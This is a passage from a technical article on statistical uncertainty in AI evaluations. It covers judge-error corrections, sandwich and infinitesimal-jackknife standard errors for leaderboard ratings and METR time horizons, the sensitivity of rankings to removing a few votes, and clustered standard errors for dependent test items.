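where m is the number of labelled responses and q comes from n other responses. Plain PPI sets λ to 1, while a variant called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. Both are sums of two averages, so the influence values are λ(ŷ_i − q) for a judged response and y_j − λŷ_j minus its mean for a labelled one. The variance is

Var = λ² q(1 − q)/n + Var(y − λŷ)/m

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that plain PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in this design. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, without further assumptions, no estimator is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best λ.

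The next table applies the variance formulas to the example's judge and failure rate, with 1,000 judged responses and 300 randomly chosen responses that people label.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 |
| PPI | 1.6 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.40 | 1.1 |

Two of the three corrections do worse than using human labels alone. When failures are uncommon, the judge's false alarms can add more noise than the extra responses remove. According to a formula by Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity makes the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged responses. Many safety failure rates are below 17%. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate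 enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

PPI++ therefore seems the better default when the labels come from a random sample of the evaluation itself. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any metric that is an average over items. In the paper's test on image classifiers, adding the unlabelled data helped about as much as having 50% more human labels.

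Lee and colleagues show that PPI fails when the calibration set has a different mix of failures and acceptable responses from the evaluation set. For example, in the original calibration set of 100 failures and 200 acceptable responses, the judge missed ten failures and raised ten false alarms. Its average error there is zero, so plain PPI would leave the raw 10% unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction depends only on the error rates within each group, so it gives 5.9%.

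To deal with the shortage of labels, Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. Their method had up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and a version that groups responses by the judge's confidence had up to 30% lower error than the best alternative. The restriction introduces some bias to reduce variance. A closed-form interval that measures only the variance could therefore be centred on the wrong value, so an evaluator who needs an upper bound should first check the interval's coverage by simulation.

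## Can it replace refitting when the score comes from a statistical model?

Some evaluation scores come from a statistical model fitted to the results. Leaderboards turn votes into ratings this way, and METR turns successes and failures on tasks into a "time horizon". The bootstrap refits the statistical model in every round, while the infinitesimal jackknife needs only the original fit and some matrix algebra. When the data determine the fit well, the two methods give nearly the same standard error.

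### The sandwich variance

A fitted model usually satisfies the same kind of equation as F1 did:

Σ w_i g_i(θ) = 0

Here θ can be a list of parameters, and g_i, the gradient of the loss on item i, is a list of the same length. Moving a small weight ε towards item i adds ε g_i to the sum. The parameters then have to shift by some amount Δ to bring the sum back to zero. That shift changes the sum by HΔ, where H is the average Hessian, so HΔ = −ε g_i and

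U_i = −H⁻¹ g_i

Each item now has one influence value per parameter. Multiplying these values in pairs, instead of squaring a single one, gives the variances and covariances of all the parameters:

Var(θ) = (1/n²) Σ U_i U_iᵀ = H⁻¹ [(1/n²) Σ g_i g_iᵀ] H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because it has an inverse Hessian on each side. Regression software often prints the simpler H⁻¹/n instead. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the two agree in large samples if the model describes the data correctly, but only the sandwich variance remains valid if it doesn't.

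Inverting H takes most of the computation, as Giordano and colleagues point out, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For a leaderboard of 300 AI models, the inversion takes tens of millions of multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second.

### Ratings from votes

The leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, the voting website, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating θ and assumes that

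P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Only differences between ratings matter, so the analyst has to fix one rating. Otherwise H has no inverse.

Suppose A wins 40 of 100 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 30. If a tie counts as half a win, A's score is 55% and its lead is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.201. The Hessian is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the influence value is 1.82 for a win, −0.20 for a tie and −2.22 for a loss. The sandwich standard error is 0.168. The simpler formula gives a larger standard error, 0.201, because it treats every vote as a win or a loss, and ties make the votes vary less than that.

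This works only if each record is a single vote. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena's usual method, which enters each vote twice and records a tie as one win and one loss. Software that treated the 200 entries as independent votes and used the simpler formula would report 0.142.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the sandwich with a pivot bootstrap, which forms an interval by reflecting the bootstrap distribution around the estimate. They simulated votes from randomly drawn true ratings, with 20 trials per setting. Coverage centred on the intended level regardless of how many AI models they included, and the two kinds of interval had almost identical widths. The test was easy for both methods because the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley–Terry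 model exactly.

Chiang and colleagues also replayed 213,576 real votes, treating the ratings from the full data as the truth. In small samples, the sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap ones but more stable. They were narrower in large samples, which is why the researchers chose the sandwich. Both kinds of interval contained the full-data ratings every time, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had widened them to hold for all the ratings at once.

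The older leaderboard code, in the FastChat repository, used the bootstrap. *Arena-Rank* replaced it with closed-form intervals. This open-source package comes from LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, which is now called Arena. The announcement reports that the package is more than 30 times faster than the FastChat version, but this figure also reflects other improvements, including a move to JAX, a library that compiles numerical code and differentiates it automatically.

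Better code can also make the bootstrap much faster. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton cut the calculation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, a factor of about 140, while still using the bootstrap. One change was to merge duplicate records. Votes with the same pair of models and the same result have the same gradient, so 50 models need at most 3,675 distinct records, however many people vote. Each bootstrap round then only needs to draw new counts for those records. The speed-ups for the bootstrap and the infinitesimal jackknife may have different starting points, so they don't show which method is faster in equally good code.

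In the announcement's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85, so its interval extends 1.96 × √10.85 = 6.46 points on each side. An earlier preview of the same model has a rating of 1097.88 with a variance of 65.67. An interval for the difference between the two ratings also needs their covariance, because both come from one fit. A rank is not a smooth metric, but LMArena explains that Arena derives a range of possible ranks from the ratings' intervals.

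### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. An evaluation involves six runs per task and takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

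METR fits a separate logistic curve for each AI model. With t for the task length, the curve is

log-odds of success = a + b log₂(t)

where b is negative because longer tasks are harder. The log-odds are zero at a 50% success rate, so the log horizon is L = −a/b. Its variance follows from the chain rule:

U_i(L) = −[U_i(a) + L U_i(b)] / b

Var(L) = [Var(a) + 2L Cov(a, b) + L² Var(b)] / b²

For example, suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 one-hour tasks and 20 of 100 sixteen-hour tasks. A logistic regression of success on the base-2 log of task length in hours gives an intercept a = 1.386 and a slope b = −0.693. The log of the 50% time horizon is L = −a/b = 2, so the horizon is 2² = 4 hours. With Var(a) = 0.0625, Var(b) = 0.0078 and Cov(a, b) = −0.0156, the standard error of L is 0.255 doublings, which gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 5.7 hours. Leaving out the covariance would raise the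 standard error to 0.44.

The formula is less reliable when the horizon lies beyond the longest tasks. If the success rates were 90% and 60%, the horizon would be 30 hours and the interval 14 to 66 hours. Fieller's method for ratios uses the same variances but doesn't treat −a/b as linear, and it gives 16 to 104 hours. The upper end moves most because a slightly flatter curve falls to 50% at a much longer task length.

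METR's own intervals are lopsided in the same way. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a bootstrap interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An interval of the same width on the log scale, centred on the estimate, would have an upper end of about 16 hours. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability relies on the upper end, so the bootstrap or Fieller's method is the safer choice here.

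METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, as Kwa and colleagues (2025) did in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and describes the current version in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each round draws from about 80 families of similar tasks, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Each fit has two parameters and a few hundred data points, so a closed-form interval would save very little time compared with the weeks of testing.

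A closed-form version would have to add up the influence values within each family, because results on similar tasks may be dependent. It would also have to account for the task weights, which METR sets to 1/√(family size) and recomputes in every round. The result depends on how the code treats a family drawn twice in the same round. If it merged the copies into one family of double size, the family's total weight would rise by 41% instead of 100%. In the linear approximation, each family's influence would then be half as large, and so would the standard error. Counting the copies as separate families better fits the idea of sampling families from a population.

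### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate a test-taker's ability from which questions they passed, allowing for the questions' difficulty. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They found three broad abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. For each ability, a fixed test of 25 questions gave an estimate close to the one from the full set.

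In a common version, the chance that an AI model with ability θ passes item i is

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^−d_i(θ − c_i))

where c_i is the item's difficulty and d_i its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If the analyst already knows c_i and d_i, ability is the only parameter left to fit. With s_i equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

Var(θ) = Σ d_i² (s_i − p_i)² / [Σ d_i² p_i (1 − p_i)]²

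This variance leaves out the uncertainty in the difficulties and discriminations. With 5,000 items there are about 10,000 of these parameters, and each item's pair is estimated from only 192 responses. Software can handle a Hessian of that size when most of its entries are zero, but the usual large-sample theory assumes few parameters relative to the data. Refitting the item parameters on resampled AI models would be a useful check.

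### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis produces a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data and prior assumptions. Software usually represents this distribution with thousands of random draws, which can be slow to produce. A bootstrap has to produce a new set of draws in every round.

The infinitesimal jackknife can reuse the original draws. Let ℓ_i(θ) be the log-likelihood of record i, meaning the log of the probability that the model gives to that record. Giving the record extra weight multiplies the posterior by e^(weight × ℓ_i), which favours parameter values that explain the record well. The derivative of the posterior mean of any quantity q(θ) is then a covariance over the posterior draws:

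U_i = n Cov(ℓ_i, q)

The analyst subtracts the average of the U_i from each one and uses the ordinary variance formula. This closely resembles Efron's covariance formula for bootstrap runs but has far less Monte Carlo error. If the model is correct, with T independent draws and p parameters, the variance is too high by roughly p/T of the posterior variance, which is a third of a percent for ten parameters and 3,000 draws.

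*Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Luo and Ji, 2026) compares this method with the bootstrap and with the posterior standard deviation, the usual Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Luo and Ji simulated data for six quantities common in social science. The table shows the average standard error for three of them, with the coverage of the 95% interval in brackets.

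| Quantity and data | True standard error | Posterior standard deviation | Infinitesimal jackknife | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two regression slopes, correct model, 200 records | 0.031 | 0.031 (94%) | 0.030 (93%) | 0.031 (93%) |
| Product of two regression slopes, wrong model, 1,000 records | 0.201 | 0.034 (58%) | 0.098 (94%) | 0.097 (93%) |
| Share of variance between five groups, wrong model, 600 records | 0.040 | 0.027 (84%) | 0.036 (92%) | 0.037 (93%) |
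| Share of variance between clusters, wrong model, 40 clusters | 0.082 | 0.056 (83%) | 0.056 (73%) | 0.055 (79%) |

The infinitesimal jackknife and the bootstrap agree closely in every row, even where both are wrong. In the second row, a few samples with extreme values inflated the true standard error, and both methods give about half of it. In the last row, 40 clusters were too few for either method, and the infinitesimal jackknife had the worst coverage.

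The infinitesimal jackknife took at most 0.41 seconds per data set, while a bootstrap with 100 refits took between 1.1 and 3 seconds. That made it 7 to 27 times faster, but the time saved was too small to matter. If one fit took an hour, 200 refits would take more than eight days on a single machine. Replacing refits is therefore most useful for large Bayesian models, but Luo and Ji tested only simple ones and did not use the gradient-based samplers common for complex models.

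### Where the formula fails

If a new AI model wins all 20 of its votes against one opponent, the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite solution, because a higher rating always fits the wins better. The Hessian shrinks towards zero as the rating rises. The same problem affects the difficulty of an item that every AI model passes and the time horizon of an agent that passes every task.

Analysts often add a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero, which makes the estimate finite. With a penalty of θ²/2, the new model's estimated lead is 2.13. But all 20 votes are identical, so moving weight between them doesn't change the estimate. Every influence value is therefore zero, and so is the standard error. A bootstrap also gives zero, because every round draws the same 20 wins.

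The Hessian can also be nearly singular without any perfect record. If only three votes link two groups of AI models, the comparison between the groups depends entirely on those votes. The sandwich gives a large standard error, but that estimate also depends on just those three votes. About 5% of bootstrap rounds would include none of them, making the comparison impossible in those rounds. METR's suite has a similar weakness at its upper end, where no task is longer than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

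Strong regularisation (a large penalty) causes bias that neither the bootstrap nor the sandwich variance measures. A bootstrap that refits with the penalty reproduces the bias in every round, and the sandwich variance describes variation around the biased value. For example, METR's fit mistakenly included a penalty on the slope until March 2026, which made all the curves too shallow. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

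A related problem is that the statistical model may have the wrong form. The sandwich gives a valid standard error for the best-fitting curve, but that curve may still describe the data poorly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, and the logistic curve could not follow such a sudden drop.

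Better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's real failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed its 50% point further out. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%, though the results generally stayed within the wide bootstrap intervals.

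Those intervals also leave out errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25% to 40%, but the correction is very uncertain. An evaluator should report such alternative fits next to the interval, whichever method produced it.

### Removing a few votes

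Influence values can also show whether a conclusion depends on a handful of records. Removing a set of votes changes the gap between two ratings by about −1/n times the sum of those votes' influence values on the gap. Huang and colleagues used this to find the votes whose removal would do most to reverse a ranking. They then refitted the model without those votes, so every reversal they report was confirmed by refitting, although the search can miss some. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

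On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the first- and second-placed models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The table shows results for several sets of human votes. In the last column, "leaders" means all the models whose bootstrap intervals don't place them below another model.

| Data | Votes | Removals that change the top model | Removals that change the group of leaders |
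|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

A standard error does not measure this sensitivity, because it describes random variation, while these removals are chosen to change the result the most. Suppose A wins 52% of 10,000 votes against B. The 95% interval for A's share is 51% to 53%, so A is clearly ahead. Removing 401 of A's wins, about 4% of all votes, would put B ahead. With a million votes split the same way, the interval would be a tenth as wide, but removing about 4% of the votes would still reverse the result. ICML's abstract for a 2026 keynote on this work also states that the sensitivity does not disappear as data accumulates.

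In the Chatbot Arena case, however, a standard error for the gap would have been a good warning. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Random removals of that size shift the gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors, which makes the order of the two models close to a coin toss. Webdev Arena is a better example of fragility that a standard error doesn't measure. Its bootstrap intervals put one model alone at the top, but removing 1.5% of the votes ended that model's sole lead.

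Such a result should worry an evaluator if the votes are not a true random sample, because the interval alone is then not enough. Volunteers choose their own prompts, and a slightly different group of volunteers could easily shift a few percent of the votes.

Time horizons can depend on a few tasks in the same way. When METR left out its 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. An evaluator who has already computed influence values to get a standard error can sort them to find such tasks, then refit the curve once without those tasks.

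## What happens when test items are not independent?

Every formula so far assumes that each item is an independent random draw from the population. Many test sets instead contain groups of related items. An evaluator who needs 200 prompts may write 50 and have a language model paraphrase each one three times. A developer may translate a test into ten languages, fill one template with the names of forty chemicals, or set several agent tasks in the same simulated company. Running a model five times on each prompt also produces groups of related results.

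If a system fails on one version of a request, it will probably fail on the next version too, so the second result adds less information than an unrelated request would. The metric is usually still a fair estimate, but a standard error that treats the items as independent will be too small.

Two items can resemble each other and still be independent. If an evaluator draws prompts at random from user logs and two of them happen to concern fraud, neither draw affected the other. Dependence arises when choosing one item means including others with it, such as a prompt and its paraphrases, and a group of items chosen together this way is called a cluster. The repairs allow any kind of dependence within a cluster but assume that different clusters are independent.

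### The item-by-item bootstrap fails too

Suppose the 200 conversations in the running example are really 50 conversations with three paraphrases each, and all four versions of a conversation have the same outcome. The stored records look the same, so the infinitesimal jackknife still gives F1 a standard error of 0.048 and the ordinary bootstrap still gives 0.049.

The bootstrap's rounds vary less than fresh evaluations would, because it draws each version of a conversation separately. One round might contain two versions of one conversation, five of another and none of a third, whereas a fresh evaluation would include all four versions of each conversation. Miller notes that related questions violate a key assumption of both the bootstrap and the simple formula. Switching from the formula to the bootstrap therefore doesn't solve the problem if the evaluator still resamples single items.

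### Summing influence values within clusters

The repair adds one step to the infinitesimal jackknife. The analyst sums the influence values within each cluster g before squaring:

C_g = Σ U_i over the items in cluster g

Var = (1/n²) Σ C_g²

Here n is still the number of items. Changing a cluster's weight changes the weights of all its items together, so the metric moves in proportion to C_g. The calculation for the 50 clusters of four conversations is as follows.

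| Outcome of all four versions | Clusters | C_g | Clusters × C_g² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 10 | 4.082 | 166.6 |
| False positive | 3 | −5.102 | 78.1 |
| Missed harmful request | 5 | −5.102 | 130.2 |
| True negative | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | | 374.8 |

The variance is 374.8 / 200² = 0.00937 and the standard error is 0.097, twice the earlier value. The 95% interval widens from 0.619–0.809 to 0.525–0.904, and the one-sided lower bound falls from 0.635 to 0.555.

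The bootstrap must also resample by cluster, drawing 50 whole clusters with replacement in each round. This gives a standard error of about 0.10. Leaving out one cluster at a time and applying the ordinary jackknife formula to the 50 results gives 0.101. All three methods require the evaluator to have stored which items belong to the same cluster.

To compare two systems on clustered items, the analyst sums the paired differences in influence values within each cluster. For Bayesian models, Luo and Ji replace the log-likelihood of a single record with that of a whole cluster, and the same posterior draws then give one influence value per cluster.

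### The design effect

Squaring C_g produces the squared influence values of the old formula plus a product U_i U_j for every pair of items in the cluster. If every cluster has m items, and ρ is the correlation between the influence values of two items in the same cluster, these products multiply the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the example, m is 4 and ρ is 1, so the variance is four times as large as it would be with independent conversations, and the 200 conversations give only as precise an estimate as 50 independent ones. If the paraphrases had often led to different outcomes, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect would have been 1.9 and the standard error 0.067.

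Occasionally ρ is negative. Some safety tests pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. A classifier that reacts only to the wording flags both or neither, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50% in any sample of pairs, ρ is −1 and the design effect is 0. With 100 pairs, the item-by-item formula would give a standard error of 3.5 points, when the true standard error is 0.

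Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic's models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains translations of the same mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the value of ρ calculated from the ratio and the average cluster size, which is only approximate when cluster sizes differ.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Item-by-item SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Approximate ρ |
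|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP's 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H loses little information because it has only three or four questions per passage and the answers are nearly unrelated. An evaluator can't tell from the number of questions alone how much information a benchmark loses, so Miller recommends also reporting the number of clusters.

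### Coverage when the truth is known

Hong and colleagues tested the clustered standard error on simulated data, where they knew the true value of each metric. They generated 2,000 data sets per setting, with 50, 100 or 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. Each observation had a hidden normal variable that determined its true class and the classifier's prediction, and these variables were correlated within a cluster. In one design, all pairs in a cluster had the same correlation, either 0.5 or 0.8. In the other, only neighbouring observations had the full correlation, and it weakened with distance, as in measurements over time. The simulations covered accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient for two classes, and two versions of F1 for three classes.

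The cluster-robust intervals, which use the summed influence values, contained the true value 90% to 96% of the time in all these settings. Coverage was lowest in data sets with 50 clusters. With an equal correlation of 0.8, intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value only 17% to 45% of the time, depending on the metric. Their coverage was 71% to 93% when the correlation faded with distance.

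Hong and colleagues then tested a harder case, with only 25 clusters and 1% of the observations positive. The table shows coverage of the 95% intervals for F1, for a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and an equal correlation of 0.8.

| Clusters | 20% positive, cluster-robust | 20% positive, clusters ignored | 1% positive, cluster-robust | 1% positive, clusters ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
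| 25 | 86% | 24% | 41% | 14% |
| 50 | 92% | 25% | 59% | 16% |
| 100 | 94% | 25% | 70% | 17% |
| 200 | 94% | 25% | 80% | 19% |

An interval that ignores the clusters gets narrower as data accumulates, but it stays too narrow by the same factor.

The 1% columns are worrying for safety work, where harmful cases are often scarce. With 25 clusters, the true standard deviation of F1 across data sets was 12.5 points, but the cluster-robust standard error averaged 5.0. This is probably because strong correlation concentrates most of the positives in a few clusters, and a typical sample contains too few of those clusters to show how much they vary. Even 200 clusters, with about 40,000 observations, gave only 80% coverage. When the correlation faded with distance, so that positives were spread more evenly, 25 clusters gave 92% coverage. Evaluators should therefore count both the total number of clusters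 and the number that contain a harmful case.

The same paper includes a real example with smartphone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities. The researchers trained a small classifier on two people, used three more for planning, and tested whether its average F1 over the six activities exceeded 0.755 on the remaining 25. It scored 0.774. Treating all observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.004 and a p-value below 0.001. Treating each person as a cluster raised the standard error to 0.020 and the p-value to 0.18. These standard errors imply a ρ of only about 0.06, which has a large effect here because each person contributed several hundred observations.

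A similar calculation can tell an evaluator how many clusters to collect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of observations is approximately

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² V / (θ₁ − θ₀)²

where θ₀ is the limit the metric has to beat, θ₁ its expected value, and V is N times the clustered variance, estimated from a pilot. Dividing N by the average cluster size gives the number of clusters. In a simulated F1 test with 100 observations per cluster, the formula called for 71 clusters, and the test then succeeded in 80.2% of trials. The pilot in that simulation had 2,000 clusters, though. A realistic pilot would estimate V much less precisely, so it makes sense to collect more clusters than the formula requires.

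### Five ways to resample repeated runs

Repeated runs of a model on one prompt are the simplest kind of cluster. Indeed's engineers compared five bootstrap schemes on a simulated model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. They ran 2,000 trials with 5,000 rounds each. The table gives their results for 200 inputs with five runs per input, along with the closed-form interval calculated from each input's average score. The first scheme uses a single run per input.

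| Method | Coverage of 95% interval | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Draw inputs that have one run each | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Draw inputs, then one of the five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Draw inputs and keep all five runs (cluster bootstrap) | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Draw inputs, then redraw five runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Take the most common of the five answers, then draw inputs | 0.0% | 8.9 |
| Closed-form interval | 94.7% | 5.9 |

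With 2,000 trials, the coverage figures have a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between the cluster bootstrap's 95.2% and the formula's 94.7% could easily be due to chance.

Drawing one of the five runs gives an interval for an estimate based on one run. The reported accuracy averages all five, so this interval is more than twice as wide as necessary. Redrawing runs within each input counts the randomness of the answers roughly twice, because drawing whole inputs already includes it. METR's hierarchical bootstrap for time horizons also redraws attempts within tasks, so its intervals are probably somewhat too wide for the same reason.

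Taking the most common answer fails because it measures a different system. With two possible answers and 70% accuracy, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. That is the right figure to estimate only if the deployed system also takes a vote.

Nearly all inputs were about equally hard for the simulated model, and the correlation ρ between runs on the same input was 0.025. With five runs per input, the design effect is only 1.1, so this is a mild test of dependence. It shows that resampling or averaging by input works, but treating all 1,000 runs as independent would have worked almost as well here.

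Indeed's engineers also worked out what extra runs are worth. With the number of inputs fixed, going from one run to k runs multiplies the width of the interval by

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

This factor is √(design effect / k), and it never falls below √ρ, no matter how many runs the evaluator does. The engineers checked the formula on the mathematics and biology questions of MMLU-Pro. They asked each model every question five times with instructions to reason step by step and five times without, and estimated ρ for the difference in correctness. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, ρ was 0.89, and five runs narrowed the interval by 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, ρ was 0.02, and the interval shrank by more than half. They suggest starting with three to five runs per input, which is enough to estimate ρ and decide whether more are worthwhile.

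### Few clusters

A variance estimated from G clusters is calculated from only G values, one per cluster, however many items the clusters contain. The small-sample correction is therefore G/(G − 1), as in Luo and Ji's formula, and the t multiplier has G − 1 degrees of freedom. Together they widen a 95% interval by 4% with 50 clusters, 7% with 25, 22% with 10 and 58% with 5. The F1 interval for the 50 clusters of conversations becomes 0.518 to 0.911.

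The t distribution is exact only when the cluster sums are normally distributed and have equal variances. If one cluster is much larger than the rest, or contains most of the failures, the standard error is less reliable than it would be with G similar clusters. An easy check is the share of Σ C_g² that comes from the largest cluster. If that share is half, the standard error depends mainly on that one cluster.

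Corrections of this size can't fix the rare-class cases in the simulation by Hong and colleagues, where the standard error was too small by a factor of 2.5. They suggest finite-sample corrections or a cluster bootstrap when there are few clusters, and know of no exact method that works for all smooth metrics and any kind of dependence. The cluster bootstrap is not clearly better. For an average over five equal clusters, its standard error is about 11% too small even with unlimited rounds, because its variance lacks the factor G/(G − 1). Engineers at Indeed cite work by Field and Welsh in which it consistently underestimated the variance when there were few clusters. Leaving out one cluster at a time seems better for a safety bound, since the ordinary jackknife tends to overestimate the variance and G recalculations take almost no compute.

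### Items crossed with attacks or judges

Some results belong to two clusters at once. For example, a red team may try each of 10 attacks on each of 20 harmful requests. Results for the same attack are related, as are results for the same request, so grouping by attack alone or by request alone does not produce independent clusters.

Hong and colleagues point to a method for this case that the economist Colin Cameron and two co-authors published in 2011. The analyst calculates the clustered variance three times and combines the results:

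Var = V_A + V_B − V_AB

V_A comes from summing the influence values by attack, V_B from summing them by request, and V_AB from summing them within each combination of attack and request. Both V_A and V_B include the variation of single combinations, so subtracting V_AB leaves it counted once.

Suppose two of the ten attacks succeed on the same ten of the twenty requests and the other eight never succeed. The success rate is 20/200, or 10%. Summing the deviations from this rate by attack gives 8 for each of the two successful attacks and −2 for each of the other eight, so V_A is 160/200² = 0.0040. Summing them by request gives 1 for each of the ten requests where attacks succeed and −1 for each of the other ten, so V_B is 20/200² = 0.0005. With one run per combination, V_AB is 18/200² = 0.00045.

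| Grouping | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| All 200 results independent | 2.1 |
| By request | 2.2 |
| By attack | 6.3 |
| By attack and request | 6.4 |

Treating only the requests as test items would miss nearly all the uncertainty. The one-sided upper bound on the success rate is 21.7% with the two-way standard error and a t multiplier for ten attacks, compared with 13.5% if the results were assumed independent. A bootstrap that redraws both the attacks and the requests in each round gives a slightly larger standard error, about 6.9 points, because it counts part of the variation of individual attack-request combinations more than once.

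The two-way formula can produce a negative variance. If every attack had the same success rate, and every request did too, V_A and V_B would both be zero and the result would be −V_AB. Taking the largest of the three variances is a sensible fallback.

Whether to treat attacks as clusters depends on the claim. An evaluator who only wants to bound how well these ten attacks work can treat them as fixed, average over them for each request and cluster by request. A bound on attacks of this kind in general also has to account for the chance that the red team could have found a different ten. The same choice applies to AI judges. Three judges are far too few to estimate how much judges vary, so an evaluator who uses three would do better to report a failure rate "according to these judges" and show the three rates separately.

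### Choosing the clusters

Clusters are best defined by how the test items were made. If the evaluator stored the template, source document or original prompt behind each item, those labels define the clusters. Otherwise, the evaluator can group near-duplicates by text similarity, though this will miss items whose shared origin is less visible. When groups are nested, such as paraphrases of prompts within scenarios, Hong and colleagues advise clustering at the highest level whose groups are independent of each other. The sum C_g then includes every kind of dependence at lower levels, but there are fewer clusters.

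Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined how much the choice matters on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Kotawala took the ten best models on a public leaderboard and checked whether the benchmark was large enough to separate each model from the next. A gap counted as resolved if the benchmark had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% significance level.

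Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when the questions were treated as independent, and six were unresolved when they were clustered by subject. The median ρ was only 0.001, but subjects averaged 859 questions each, so the design effects ranged from 1.0 to 31.5. Resolving the 6.6-point gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, which is more than the test contains. That gap was still about 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero, so "unresolved" here doesn't mean that the gap could easily be due to chance.

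The count changed with the grouping. Dividing the questions at random into 14 groups brought it back to four, as expected. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions into four levels of difficulty gave nine. The last figure deserves little weight, because Kotawala measured difficulty by how many of the same ten models got a question right. Groups built from the scores will always contain related scores, and we can't infer from them which questions entered the test together.

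Whether to treat the 14 subjects as clusters depends on which subjects the result is meant to cover. If every future version of the test would cover the same 14, they are fixed categories, and the formula for averages over harm categories applies. Differences between subjects then add nothing to the variance. Clustering by subject is right if the 14 stand for a wider range of subjects that the benchmark's builders could have chosen. Similarly, harm categories are fixed if the claim covers only the listed kinds of harm. If a developer uses the result to argue that a model is safe in general, including against kinds of harm nobody listed, the categories are clusters, and with only a dozen of them the confidence interval will be wide.

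### Scenarios and runs in an agent test

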